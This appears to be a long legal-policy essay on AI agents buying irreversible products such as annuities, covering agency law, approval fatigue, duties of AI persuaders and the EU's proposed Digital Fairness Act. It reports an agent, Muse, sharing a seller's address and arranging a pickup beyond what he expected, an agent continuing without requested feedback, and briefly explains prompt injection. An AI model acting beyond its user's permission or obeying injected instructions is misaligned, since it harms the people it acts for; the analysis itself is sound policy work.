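The protections described so far depend on the man seeing the quote and tapping the button himself. An AI agent could request the quote, accept the terms and pay for the annuity while he is asleep. He might have authorised all of this in one sentence a week earlier, before he knew which insurer the agent would choose or what income he would get.

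### What current agents do with and without approval

OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI opened them to Plus subscribers on 2 December. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that notices a price cut on a television the user recently bought, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Meta's rival agent, Muse, can send emails, book travel, fill in forms and negotiate. According to Meta (2026), Muse keeps working after the user closes the app.

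OpenAI and Meta both require the user's approval for purchases. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check every time an agent buys something through the wallet. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* that the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then confirms with a check such as Face ID. Meta's Muse asks for approval before it makes a purchase or sends an email. According to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), Muse asks each time, even if the shopper has already connected the shop and saved a card. One payment method issues a virtual card that works only for the approved purchase. The British partners Meta has named sell things like electronics and train tickets, not annuities, which are usually hard to reverse.

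Users can also give standing permissions. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes one setting that makes ChatGPT ask before it reads or changes anything in an app, and another that lets it read without asking. Users of Muse choose whether it can only read their email or can also send messages.

A standing permission can cover more than the user expects. In September 2026, Matt Robb of Toronto was using Meta's Muse to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), he had allowed it to reply to messages but expected it to ask again before anyone visited. Muse agreed a price, gave the buyer his address and arranged a pickup while he was out. Meta investigated, and Sood's *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether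 Muse had exceeded its permissions. Even if it hadn't, Robb did not realise he was agreeing to share his address, and he can't undo the disclosure.

### How specific the authorisation is

The man could authorise an annuity purchase in three ways. The incomes here are invented.

| Authorisation | What he tells the agent | What he knows at that point |
|---|---|---|
| General, in advance | "Sort out my pension" | Neither the product nor its terms |
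| Within limits | "Buy a lifetime annuity if it pays at least £11,000 a year" | The product and the lowest income he will accept |
| Approval of each act | "Buy this one, from this insurer, at £11,400 a year" | The final terms |

Agents that buy things currently use the third kind, but companies are preparing for the second. OpenAI expects people to eventually approve purchases in advance by setting spending limits, categories or time periods (Steele, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, 2026). American Express is developing a system that checks each agent's purchase against limits the customer has set (Begeek, *Achats par IA*, 2026).

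None of the limits OpenAI mentions depends on whether the user can undo the purchase. A £150,000 spending limit would let the agent buy either an irreversible annuity or a fund that the man could sell a week later. A £10 limit would not have stopped Muse from giving out Robb's address, because sending a message costs nothing.

### When advance authorisation is enough

People delegated irreversible decisions long before AI. A collector who can't attend an auction may leave a maximum bid on a painting, and if the bid wins, she has bought it without approving the final price. Her consent is sound because she knew which painting she was bidding on, the most she might have to pay, and that a winning bid is final.

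The law of agency governs this kind of delegation. An agent is a person who acts for another, the principal. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an agent has actual authority to take an action if he reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants him to take it. The commentary adds that an act's consequences can cast doubt on whether the principal authorised it, even if the instructions leave the agent some discretion. A human broker told to "sort out my pension" could reasonably collect quotes, but he should call the client before spending the whole pension pot on something the client can't return.

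Some statutes go further and do not allow authority for certain acts to be inferred from general wording. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law that many American states have adopted, an agent may make gifts, change who inherits an account, or give up the principal's right to a survivor's annuity only if the power of attorney expressly says so.

Advance authorisation can therefore cover an irreversible act if the person knew that the act was included and that the act was permanent, and set limits on the terms still unknown. The person must also be able to withdraw the authority until the agent acts, and the agent should check again if something important changes. The man's instruction to buy at £11,000 or more could meet this standard, but only if he knew enough to choose the figure. If he didn't know that his heart condition might bring him £12,500, the agent could stay within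 his limit and still make a purchase he would have refused.

The woman at the clinic can't delegate her decision in this way. An agent could book her appointment and pay the fee, but as a competent adult she has to consent to the surgery herself. She also couldn't usefully set limits in advance, because her own wishes are what is most likely to change.

An agent without actual authority can still bind a principal through apparent authority, which exists when something the principal did leads the other party to reasonably believe the agent has permission. If a person gave an AI agent their pension login, an insurer might rely on that. But an insurer that knows it is dealing with software has good reason to ask for proof when the sale is irreversible. Constantin notes that each ChatGPT Wallet approval creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy. An insurer could require a similar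 record before selling.

A principal can also ratify an unauthorised act by accepting it afterwards. If the man discovers the annuity and keeps the monthly payments, a court may treat that as agreement. Under the Restatement, ratification generally doesn't bind someone who didn't know the material facts, so he might not be bound if he thought the payments were withdrawals from a pot he still owned. Ratification is a poor substitute for consent to something irreversible because by then he can no longer choose to keep his pot.

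### Software as an agent

These rules don't apply directly to AI. The Restatement's commentary states that a computer program can't be a legal principal or agent, and treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believed, and it is unclear whether a language model believes anything. A human agent who exceeds his authority may also have to compensate the other party, which software can't do because it has no money.

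One response is to treat everything the program does as the user's own act. This is simple and suits programs that follow fixed instructions. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court dealt with automated cryptocurrency trades made at about 250 times the market price after a technical fault. The court held the exchange liable for cancelling them. To decide whether anyone had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the trading program, because the program could only do what he had coded. A language model's developer can't tell in advance how it will carry out an instruction such as "sort out my pension".

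It would be fairer to borrow the test of actual authority and ask what a reasonable human agent would have taken the man's words to mean. A court can apply that test without deciding whether software has beliefs. The man should not be bound by the purchase if it went beyond that meaning and the insurer had no good reason to think he had authorized it.

### American rules on electronic agents

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every US state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing what it does. Under the act, two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew about their actions or the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 stops courts from rejecting a contract only because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it binds. Neither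 law defines how specific that person's instructions must be.

The 1999 Act does help people who make mistakes. Suppose an American types $150,000 instead of $15,000 into an insurer's automated system, and the system gives him no chance to check or correct the figure. He can get out of the contract if he promptly reports the error, returns what he received and hasn't benefited from it. The insurer's terms can't remove this right.

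The rule covers an error an individual makes when dealing with someone else's electronic agent. If the man's own agent adds the extra zero, he has made no error himself, and the two programs may have dealt only with each other. A confirmation page might not help, because the agent would probably confirm its own mistake. The Act's drafters expected that AI might one day let programs act autonomously, and suggested that courts could interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly. But they didn't write an error rule for that situation, so the man would have to rely on the general law of mistake, which is usually harder to use.

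### Who pays for a mistaken purchase

Card protections often don't cover purchases made by an AI agent that the cardholder has authorised. American federal law limits a credit cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50, but a purchase counts as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* quotes Aaron Painter, whose company sells identity checks, as saying that banks hold customers responsible once they have authorised an AI to act. It also reports that American Express is the only card company offering protection against incorrect AI purchases. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) calls the legal protections "murky".

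Other schemes cover different problems. ChatGPT Wallet keeps a card's existing protections for eligible disputes, such as one over a defective item. Muse users who pay with Link, a digital wallet, are covered for lost or damaged goods and some returns. Neither scheme seems designed to cover an annuity that works as described but that the customer never wanted.

Some businesses avoid the problem by refusing to deal with agents. Constantin reports that Amazon, United Airlines and the broker Schwab block them in various ways. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) describes the bank's ban on agents shopping with card details that customers have given them. A ban protects people from mistaken purchases but also keeps out agents that might find a better deal.

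The loss from a mistaken purchase should generally fall on whoever could most easily have prevented the mistake. If a man asks an AI agent for the wrong product, he should bear the loss. If he asks for quotes and the agent buys an annuity, the company that runs the agent should pay, since he couldn't have corrected its interpretation. The insurer should take the annuity back if it sold him something permanent without checking that he had approved the purchase.

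### EU law and contracts that no human has read

*Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a July 2026 paper by law professor Christoph Busch for the European think tank CERRE, points out that EU consumer law assumes a human buyer. For example, a shopper must explicitly acknowledge that an order obliges them to pay, usually by pressing a suitably labelled button. Busch considers it unresolved whether an agent can give this acknowledgement for them. If it can't, a shopper might owe nothing for a television that their agent ordered, and shops would have another reason to block agents.

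Disclosure rules are also hard to apply to agents, because lawmakers designed them around the limits of human attention. An agent can read every word of a contract that hardly any human would open, and could find the clause that matters, but the person it acts for learns nothing from this unless the agent tells them. Agents can also be manipulated through prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page for the agent to follow. Busch notes that EU law protects consumers from manipulative web design but has no equivalent protection for their agents.

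A customer keeps the right to cancel even if nobody read the terms, but it is less clear when the cancellation period starts. Under EU consumer law, a customer has much longer to cancel if the trader fails to tell them about the right. If a trader sends that information only to the AI agent, a court would have to decide whether the customer has received it. Agency law normally treats what a human agent knows as known to the principal. If courts applied that rule to software, the period could run out before any person knew about the purchase.

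The EU's life insurance rule, which starts the cancellation period when the customer learns of the contract, suits AI agents better, as long as "the customer" means the person. Even then, it could be disputed whether the customer has learned of the contract if the insurer emails a confirmation and an agent with access to the inbox files it before the person sees it.

Busch wants lawmakers to settle whether contracts made through agents are valid, and to build information duties, consent and redress into the technical protocols that agents use. He also wants different rules for agents that need confirmation at every step and agents that act alone. That distinction is useful, but a user who confirms every step can still have little real control.

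### Why approval requests become automatic

People stop reading requests when the answer is nearly always yes. In *Android Permissions*, Felt and colleagues (2012) found that only 17 per cent of participants paid attention to permissions when installing an app. Only 3 per cent of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

Like app users who accept permissions, doctors often choose whatever lets them carry on with what they were doing, even when a patient's safety is at stake. In a 2006 review of prescribing software, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, so overriding them was often reasonable. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians and found that the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30 per cent with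 each additional reminder in the same appointment.

Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93 per cent of the agent's permission requests. Most of those requests may well deserve approval, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless, but it does show that they rarely find a reason to refuse.

Consent becomes less informed as an AI agent becomes more reliable, because users have less reason to check what they are approving. In early 2025, OpenAI found that its first web agent, Operator, made a consequential mistake, such as emailing the wrong person, in 13 of 100 test tasks. Sherwood News reported that safeguards cut the error rate by about 90 per cent. Someone who sees a mistake in every eighth task will keep checking, but after a hundred correct purchases he has little reason to read the next request carefully, even if it is to buy an annuity.

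A fingerprint or face scan shows that the right person approved a purchase, but it doesn't show that they checked the order. People unlock their phones the same way many times a day, so the gesture soon becomes automatic. GeekRadar gives the example of an order for shoes in the wrong size, where the total looks plausible.

### An annuity purchase with two approvals

An agent could help the man buy an annuity with only two approvals, each placed just before something he can't fully undo:

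| Step | Can he undo it? | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Read his pension statements and look up rates | Nothing to undo | Standing permission |
| Send his health details to insurers | No, they will have seen them | First approval |
| Compare quotes and book a Pension Wise appointment | Yes | His original instruction |
| Buy the annuity | Only until the cancellation period ends | Second approval |

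The first request should list the insurers and the exact details they will receive. The agent can then follow up on late quotes and compare offers for two weeks without interrupting the man. Robb would have benefited from a similar request before Muse sent his address.

The second request should come after his appointment with Pension Wise, on a screen that looks very different from the one he uses for everyday purchases. It should show that he is exchanging £150,000 for an income of, say, £12,500 a year and can't get the pot back once the cancellation period ends. It should also show the next best quote and the option of leaving the money invested. The insurer should supply the figures for its own product directly, so that a mistake by the agent, or a prompt injection, can't change what he sees. Before he confirms, he should answer a teach-back question about what will happen to the money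 if he dies next year, and the purchase should stop if he gets it wrong.

His approval should apply only to that quote and expire after a day or two. If the income falls, the agent has to ask again. Silence must count as a refusal, but AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* records that this earlier OpenAI product could sometimes carry on without the feedback it had asked for. The insurer should enforce the rule by rejecting any order that lacks a valid approval, so that the protection doesn't depend on the agent behaving well.

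When the agent asks less often, it makes more choices that the man never sees. It might leave out an insurer whose website blocks agents, and he would then approve the best of a poor selection. The second request should therefore name the insurers the agent couldn't reach, and he should be able to open the full record of what it did. Researchers could test the arrangement with two groups, one that had approved 40 earlier steps and one that had approved a single step. They would hide the same error in the final quote for both groups and count how many people in each noticed it.

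During the cancellation period, the agent could keep looking for better quotes and tell the man if it finds one. That would do more to make his right to cancel useful than a notice he never reads, although insurers would probably pay everyone slightly less if many agents did it. The agent should cancel only when he tells it to, since he may not be able to get a cancelled quote back. The insurer should also confirm the purchase by post or text message, which he will see even if the agent manages his email.

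## Whether AI persuaders should carry heavier duties than human ones

An insurer can sell a customer the same annuity through a salesperson, a chatbot or an AI agent. Lawmakers have to decide whether the seller's duties should also be the same, or whether software that persuades people to make irreversible decisions needs stricter rules than a person would.

### The case for one rule

On the parity view, the same rule should apply to an act whoever performs it. Ryan Abbott, a physician and law professor, argues in *The Reasonable Robot* (2020) that the law should not discriminate between human and AI behaviour. The American judge Frank Easterbrook made a similar point about the internet in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996). He argued that general rules on sales and injuries already cover the many cases about horse sales and horse kicks, so lawyers don't need a special law of horses.

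General rules have worked for at least some chatbots. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a cheaper bereavement fare after travelling. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ruled that a company is responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and ordered the airline to pay about C$800.

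Financial regulators mostly follow the parity view. Under the rules that implement MiFID II, the EU's directive on investment services, a firm is as responsible for advice it gives through an automated system as for advice given by its employees. In Britain, the FCA requires firms that quote for annuities to ask about the customer's health and show whether another insurer would pay more. If those rules covered the man's provider, it would break them by failing to ask, whether it used a chatbot or a person. The problem would then be poor enforcement, and a special law on AI could also be poorly enforced.

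Holding AI and human persuaders to the same standard also avoids a loophole. If a stricter standard applied only to software, the provider could evade it by paying someone to read the chatbot's sentences aloud over the phone.

The weakness of the parity view is that rules for human sellers rely on practical limits that lawmakers never had to write down. A rule that lets a seller follow up an enquiry does little harm when each call takes up a salesperson's time, but it permits far more contact when software can follow up every enquiry every day at almost no cost. The same rule can therefore give customers less protection from a chatbot than from a human seller.

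### Which differences are peculiar to AI

Persuasive skill is a weak reason to regulate AI more strictly than trained human persuaders. In the fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues, the chatbot had only a small advantage over professional advisers. The law also doesn't impose extra duties on the most gifted human salespeople. If chatbots become much more persuasive than professionals, a rule could depend on the measured effect of a sales method, whether a person or a chatbot uses it.

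Scale is a better reason for giving AI persuaders heavier duties, though human sales forces can do great damage too. British banks sold millions of customers payment protection insurance, which covers loan repayments if a borrower falls ill or loses work. Many of those customers could never have claimed on it, and firms have since paid back more than £38 billion. But some human staff ignore the sales script, and some report it to a regulator or a journalist. Every copy of a chatbot works from the same instructions, so one bad objective affects every customer.

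Scale also makes precautions cheaper per customer. Suppose a thorough test of a sales chatbot costs £200,000, or £20 each for 10,000 customers. A broker with 50 annuity customers would have to charge each of them £4,000 for the same test. A regulator could reasonably require the test of the chatbot's operator but not of the broker, though a large call centre with a single script could spread the cost in much the same way as the operator.

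The argument that AI persuaders should carry heavier duties because they can use personal data is less convincing. Banks and insurers have long kept files on their customers, and a good salesperson remembers what a customer fears. A chatbot can draw on all of this during a conversation, but it isn't clear how much more persuasive that makes it. In the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less than how developers trained and prompted the model. It is wrong for a clinic to misuse health data, whether through a person or a program.

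A customer can't see whether a chatbot has a hidden goal or whether a salesperson earns an undisclosed commission, but investigators can inspect a chatbot's goal more easily than a person's motives. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024) that courts should judge AI by objective standards of conduct, since it has no intentions to examine, and put the duties on the people and companies that use it. This approach depends on good records, so there is a case for requiring operators to keep a chatbot's instructions, training rewards and conversations.

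The last difference is that a chatbot, unlike a professional, cannot lose the right to practise. A British doctor who recommended operations for the money could lose her registration, and the FCA can ban a financial adviser from the industry. That threat restrains people even when no customer complains. A furniture salesperson has no licence to lose either, so the difference matters only where software takes over work that accountable professionals used to do. One remedy is to make a named person answerable. British financial firms already have to assign responsibilities to senior managers, whom the FCA can fine or ban. The clinic has a surgeon, but she sees only a summary, so the clinic should have to name the doctor who approved what its chatbot recommends.

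These differences justify extra duties on how companies build and supervise AI sellers, such as testing, keeping records and naming a person in charge. They do much less to justify a stricter standard for what an AI may say, because if it is wrong for a chatbot to leave out the better rate, it is wrong for a salesperson too.

### Four duties applied to the two cases

Whoever does the selling, lawmakers can choose between duties of very different weight:

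| Duty | The clinic would have to | The pension provider would have to |
|---|---|---|
| Fuller disclosure | Tell the woman that it earns more from the operation than from an implant | Tell the man that the chatbot doesn't compare other insurers' rates |
| Suitability or best interest | Find out what she needs, and recommend sterilisation only if it suits her better than a reversible method | Ask about his health, savings and family, and recommend an annuity only if it suits him |
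| Loyalty | Keep its own profit out of the recommendation, or leave the recommendation to someone with no stake | Send him to a better annuity elsewhere, or stop acting as his adviser |
| Ban on AI persuasion | Let the chatbot explain sterilisation but not promote it | Let the chatbot explain annuities and give quotes but not promote a purchase |

Disclosure is the lightest duty, but most people skip online terms, and the warning and labels in the book experiment made little measurable difference. Part of the answer is to write disclosures for readers who will use them, such as regulators, journalists and the man's own AI agent, which could compare an insurer's stated limits with its rivals' in seconds. The man needs one or two facts at most, and the provider could use teach-back to make sure he has understood them.

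Under Regulation Best Interest, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2019, American brokers who recommend a security to an ordinary customer must act in that customer's best interest and not put their own interests first. They must disclose conflicts, take reasonable care over the recommendation, and eliminate sales contests and quotas that reward selling particular securities within a limited period. Under the EU's MiFID II, a firm that gives investment advice must ask about the client's knowledge, finances and objectives, including how much loss the client can bear, and recommend only what is suitable. A firm that calls its advice independent may not keep commissions.

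Neither regime covers an ordinary lifetime annuity, because it is insurance, not a security. Most American states have adopted their insurance regulators' model rule, which requires agents to act in an annuity buyer's best interest. But the rule doesn't treat the agent's pay as a material conflict of interest, and its minimum list of facts to collect includes age, income and risk tolerance but not health. An agent who sells only standard annuities could probably follow the rule and still sell one to a man with heart disease.

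A suitability standard is also easy to meet. An income of £11,400 a year may count as suitable for the man even though another insurer would pay him £12,500. The American rule against sales contests may be more useful for AI. An operator that rewards a chatbot in training for each annuity it sells has in effect given it a permanent sales quota. A regulator could forbid that reward without having to judge individual conversations.

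Doctors already have something close to a best-interest duty. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, tells them not to let financial interests affect the treatment they propose. But its guidance applies to the surgeon, not to the company that owns the clinic and wrote the chatbot's instructions.

Balkin proposed in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that online companies that collect personal data should owe their users duties like those of doctors and lawyers, though narrower than a doctor's. A company could still make money from its users, but it couldn't win their trust and then use their data against them.

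Lina Khan and David Pozen rejected the idea that platforms should owe their users a fiduciary duty in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). The directors of an American company already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders, who profit when a platform holds people's attention and sells it to advertisers. A doctor's fees may sometimes tempt her to act against a patient's interests, but a business built on targeted advertising has a constant conflict of interest with its users. Khan and Pozen expected that any duty to users would be weak enough to leave that business intact, and feared that it would distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as limiting the power of dominant firms. Balkin answered that directors must obey the law before they pursue profit, so a duty to users would simply limit what they may do for shareholders.

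That answer deals with the legal conflict but leaves the commercial one. If a man would do better with another company's annuity, an insurer that sells only its own can't advise him loyally without sending him elsewhere. A strict duty of loyalty would make the insurer choose between selling and advising. A company that sells him an AI assistant by subscription could accept the duty without changing how it earns money.

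Some evidence suggests that loyalty duties work. In *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (2019), Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi compared sales of deferred annuities in American states with and without a fiduciary duty on brokers. The duty raised buyers' risk-adjusted returns by about a quarter of a percentage point. The gain is modest, and it comes from human brokers selling a product that differs from the man's. US Senator Mark Warner has proposed a draft bill, the AI AGENT Act, that would extend the idea to software. According to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*, it would create a federal registry of trusted agents and require them to operate like fiduciaries.

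Lawmakers could forbid operators to use AI to promote certain irreversible acts, such as sterilisation or the surrender of a pension pot. They have restricted human persuasion of this kind before. Britain banned most cold calls about pensions in 2019. People with a defined-benefit pension, which pays a guaranteed income for life, must take regulated advice before exchanging it for a pot of money if it is worth more than £30,000. Since 2020, advisers have generally not been allowed to charge a fee that depends on the transfer going ahead.

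The rule on fees is the best model for AI. It applies to a particular decision because that decision is hard to undo, it removes the adviser's reason to favour one answer, and it covers advisers whether or not they use software. A similar rule for listed irreversible decisions would bar anyone who gives advice from earning more when the person goes ahead. It would also bar operators from training or selecting a chatbot by how many people it persuades. The provider could still sell annuities and the clinic could still operate, but someone else would have to make the recommendation.

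### Paternalism, cheap advice and the line between advice and selling

Any limit on persuasion may seem to treat adults as unfit to hear a strong argument. The limit on fees is easier to defend than a ban on promotion because it leaves the choice and the arguments alone. A ban could also harm the people it is supposed to protect. For example, a young childless woman who wants to be sterilised may already have met doctors who doubt her decision, and a chatbot that could explain only the drawbacks could not help her make her case. Even under a ban, the chatbot should be allowed to explain the reasons for the operation when she asks.

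Heavier duties can also make advice more expensive. Britain ended commissions on most investment advice at the end of 2012, and in 2016 the government's Financial Advice Market Review concluded that mainly wealthier people could afford good advice. The simulation by Choukhmane and colleagues suggests that AI could help everyone else.

Software can ask a few more questions at almost no cost, so a suitability duty needn't raise the price much. The greater danger is that companies afraid of being sued will make their chatbots refuse to discuss annuities. A legislature could reduce that risk by giving lighter duties to operators that have no stake in the answer and pass regular accuracy tests. The heavier duties would then fall on operators like the clinic and the pension provider.

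Advice is hard to distinguish from persuasion in a transcript. A chatbot that calls sterilisation highly reliable might be answering a question or trying to sell the procedure. Regulators would do better to look at what the operator gains, how it instructed the chatbot, and which results it rewarded. Under this test, a chatbot with no sales objective would count as an adviser even if it convinced someone. But the test would miss some bias, because an adviser with no stake can still favour famous brands, as the shopping experiment by Zac and Gal showed. Regulators could detect that bias only by comparing what the chatbot recommends to many similar people.

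### Free speech in the United States

American lawmakers have less freedom to impose any of these duties, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict or compel speech. The main case on compelled disclosure is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court upheld Ohio's power to require that information. Under the ruling, a state may make a business disclose factual, uncontroversial information about the terms of its own service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome.

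The Supreme Court took a stricter line in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. Unlicensed centres had to disclose that they were unlicensed, in as many as 13 languages. The justices held by five votes to four that both requirements probably violated the First Amendment. The notice for licensed centres described the state's services rather than the centres' own, and it concerned abortion, a controversial subject. California had also failed to show that the notice for unlicensed centres addressed a real problem. The majority declined to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with weaker protection, but it still allowed ordinary informed consent rules, which it regarded as regulation of medical practice.

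Under these cases, a state could probably require an American insurer to disclose that its chatbot sells only the insurer's own annuities, since that is a fact about its own service. A duty to quote a rival's higher rate would be harder to defend, because it concerns someone else's product. A notice that the chatbot "is designed to manipulate you" would almost certainly not count as uncontroversial fact. A state could add the clinic's higher profit from the operation to what doctors must tell patients before surgery, because that profit is a factual matter.

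A ban on persuasion would be the hardest rule to defend under the First Amendment. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from marketing their products with the help of records showing what each doctor prescribed. Vermont thought the records made the sales pitch too effective. The majority replied that "the fear that speech might persuade provides no lawful basis for quieting it". A state that banned truthful AI persuasion for being too effective would be making much the same argument. It would have a better chance with a rule on how advisers are paid, or with a ban on misleading sales talk, which the First Amendment does not protect.

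### The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act

European lawmakers don't face the same constitutional limits, and on 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed new rules on commercial persuasion. Its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply 12 months after it enters into force.

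The change from a directive to a regulation would let the Commission enforce some of the rules itself in large cross-border cases (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). A separate enforcement reform could bring fines of up to 6 per cent of a company's annual worldwide turnover (Benton, *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices*, 2026). The Commission expects the package to save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year (EUbusiness, *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online*, 2026).

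Article 10 would ban online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The Digital Services Act already has a similar rule, but only for online platforms, whereas Article 10 would cover any trader with an online interface. Unlike Article 5 of the AI Act, Article 10 would not require significant harm, so it could apply to a chatbot that causes many small losses. A one-sided selection of true facts might not count as manipulation, but a regulator could argue that it distorted the man's behaviour.

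The proposal also lists ten manipulative designs, or dark patterns, that would be unfair in all circumstances. They include fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*), as well as presenting a refusal as the wrong choice (Dolejš, *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*). If the man declined the annuity and the chatbot raised it again every week, a regulator could rely on this list without choosing between theories of manipulation.

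**AI agents.** Article 26 covers companies that offer consumers software that can make contracts for them. When someone first uses such an agent, she would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, none, or only those that meet criteria she sets, such as a price limit. She could change her choice at any time. Dolejš reports that the definition isn't tied to the AI Act's, so it may also cover simpler shopping tools that follow fixed rules.

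If an AI agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has any other conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent would have to disclose this and get the user's confirmation, even if she has told it never to ask. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an article by the law firm William Fry, calls this a duty of loyalty in the form of a product specification. An agent funded by commissions would have to ask each time, while one funded by subscriptions could act alone.

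The label "duty of loyalty" is partly right. In traditional agency law, a human agent may act despite a conflict if the principal knows about it and agrees. But the principal has to understand what she is agreeing to, and people who approve dozens of requests soon stop reading them. An agent that always attaches the same sentence about commission could satisfy the rule without getting anyone to consider the conflict. The rule may work better by changing business models, because companies that want their agents to shop without interruption would have a reason to give up commissions.

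Legal 500 reports that financial services fall outside Article 26. If the man's agent took a commission from an insurer, the new confirmation rule would therefore not apply to the annuity, although it would apply to a television. Irreversible decisions need that protection more. Existing EU law on selling insurance might cover a paid recommendation, but it wouldn't give him the three levels of control.

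The exclusion covers only part of the proposal. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains that Article 10 would absorb an existing rule against manipulative interfaces in financial contracts made at a distance. Countries could also still adopt stricter rules for financial services under the 2005 directive. A pension provider's own chatbot could therefore fall under the ban on manipulation, even though Article 26 would not cover a shopping agent that buys the annuity.

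The clinic's position is almost the reverse. Its chatbot would probably come under Article 10, because a private clinic is a business selling a service. If the woman used an agent to book and pay for the operation, and the clinic paid the agent's provider for the referral, Article 26 would require disclosure and her confirmation. Medical law would still govern her consent to the surgery.

### What critics say about the proposal

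Consumer groups and several scholars have welcomed the proposal. BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* cites a 2022 Commission study that found at least one dark pattern on 97 per cent of the most popular websites and apps. Christoph Busch told Germany's Science Media Center that the proposal closes gaps left by the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (*Digitalregeln*, Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026). Dolejš reports that Busch considers the rules on agents the most innovative part of the proposal, and that the disclosure duty is meant to stop agents from becoming "double agents".

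Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, thinks the proposal leaves people to protect themselves. It mostly requires an off switch for features that encourage compulsive use, including some interactions with AI. The Commission considered turning such features off by default but decided against it, partly to avoid disrupting businesses. In its consultation, 58 per cent of those who supported EU action preferred an opt-in. The criticism applies to AI companions too, since someone who depends on one is unlikely to look for the switch.

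The technology industry objects that much of the proposal duplicates laws that regulators have yet to enforce consistently. In *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*, a press release from the trade association CCIA Europe, Peters (2026) warns that several authorities would oversee AI chatbots and agents under different laws. CCIA Europe also thinks the ban on repeated prompts could block reminders to turn on a security feature. A narrow exception for security messages would allow these reminders without weakening the protection against chatbots that keep asking after a user refuses.

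The two sides also disagree about vulnerability. The draft would recognise as vulnerable people whose judgement is impaired by disability, age, credulity, or a sufficiently grave misfortune or circumstance. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the inclusion of personal circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal thinks the test is too demanding, because exhaustion, loneliness or money worries can change how anyone responds to pressure. CCIA Europe finds it too vague and fears that companies would have to monitor people to find out who is vulnerable.

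That last concern is serious, because a chatbot that learns to detect loneliness could also learn to exploit it. Under the articles on personalised advertising and pricing, traders need not process extra personal data to find out who is vulnerable, but this doesn't apply to the whole proposal. A protection that applied to every customer, such as a limit on advisers' pay, would avoid the problem because nobody would have to identify who is vulnerable.

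### Suits over health advice

Injured people and their families have meanwhile sued. Some of the best-known American cases concern suicide and mental health, not advice about surgery or medicines. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion app Character.AI, after the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. She alleged that the app was defectively designed and that some of its characters had claimed to be licensed therapists. In 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his death, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his dependence and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to seek help.

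In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed, without deciding whether the company was at fault. She accepted that the app could count as a product where the alleged defects lay in its design rather than in the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the case and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

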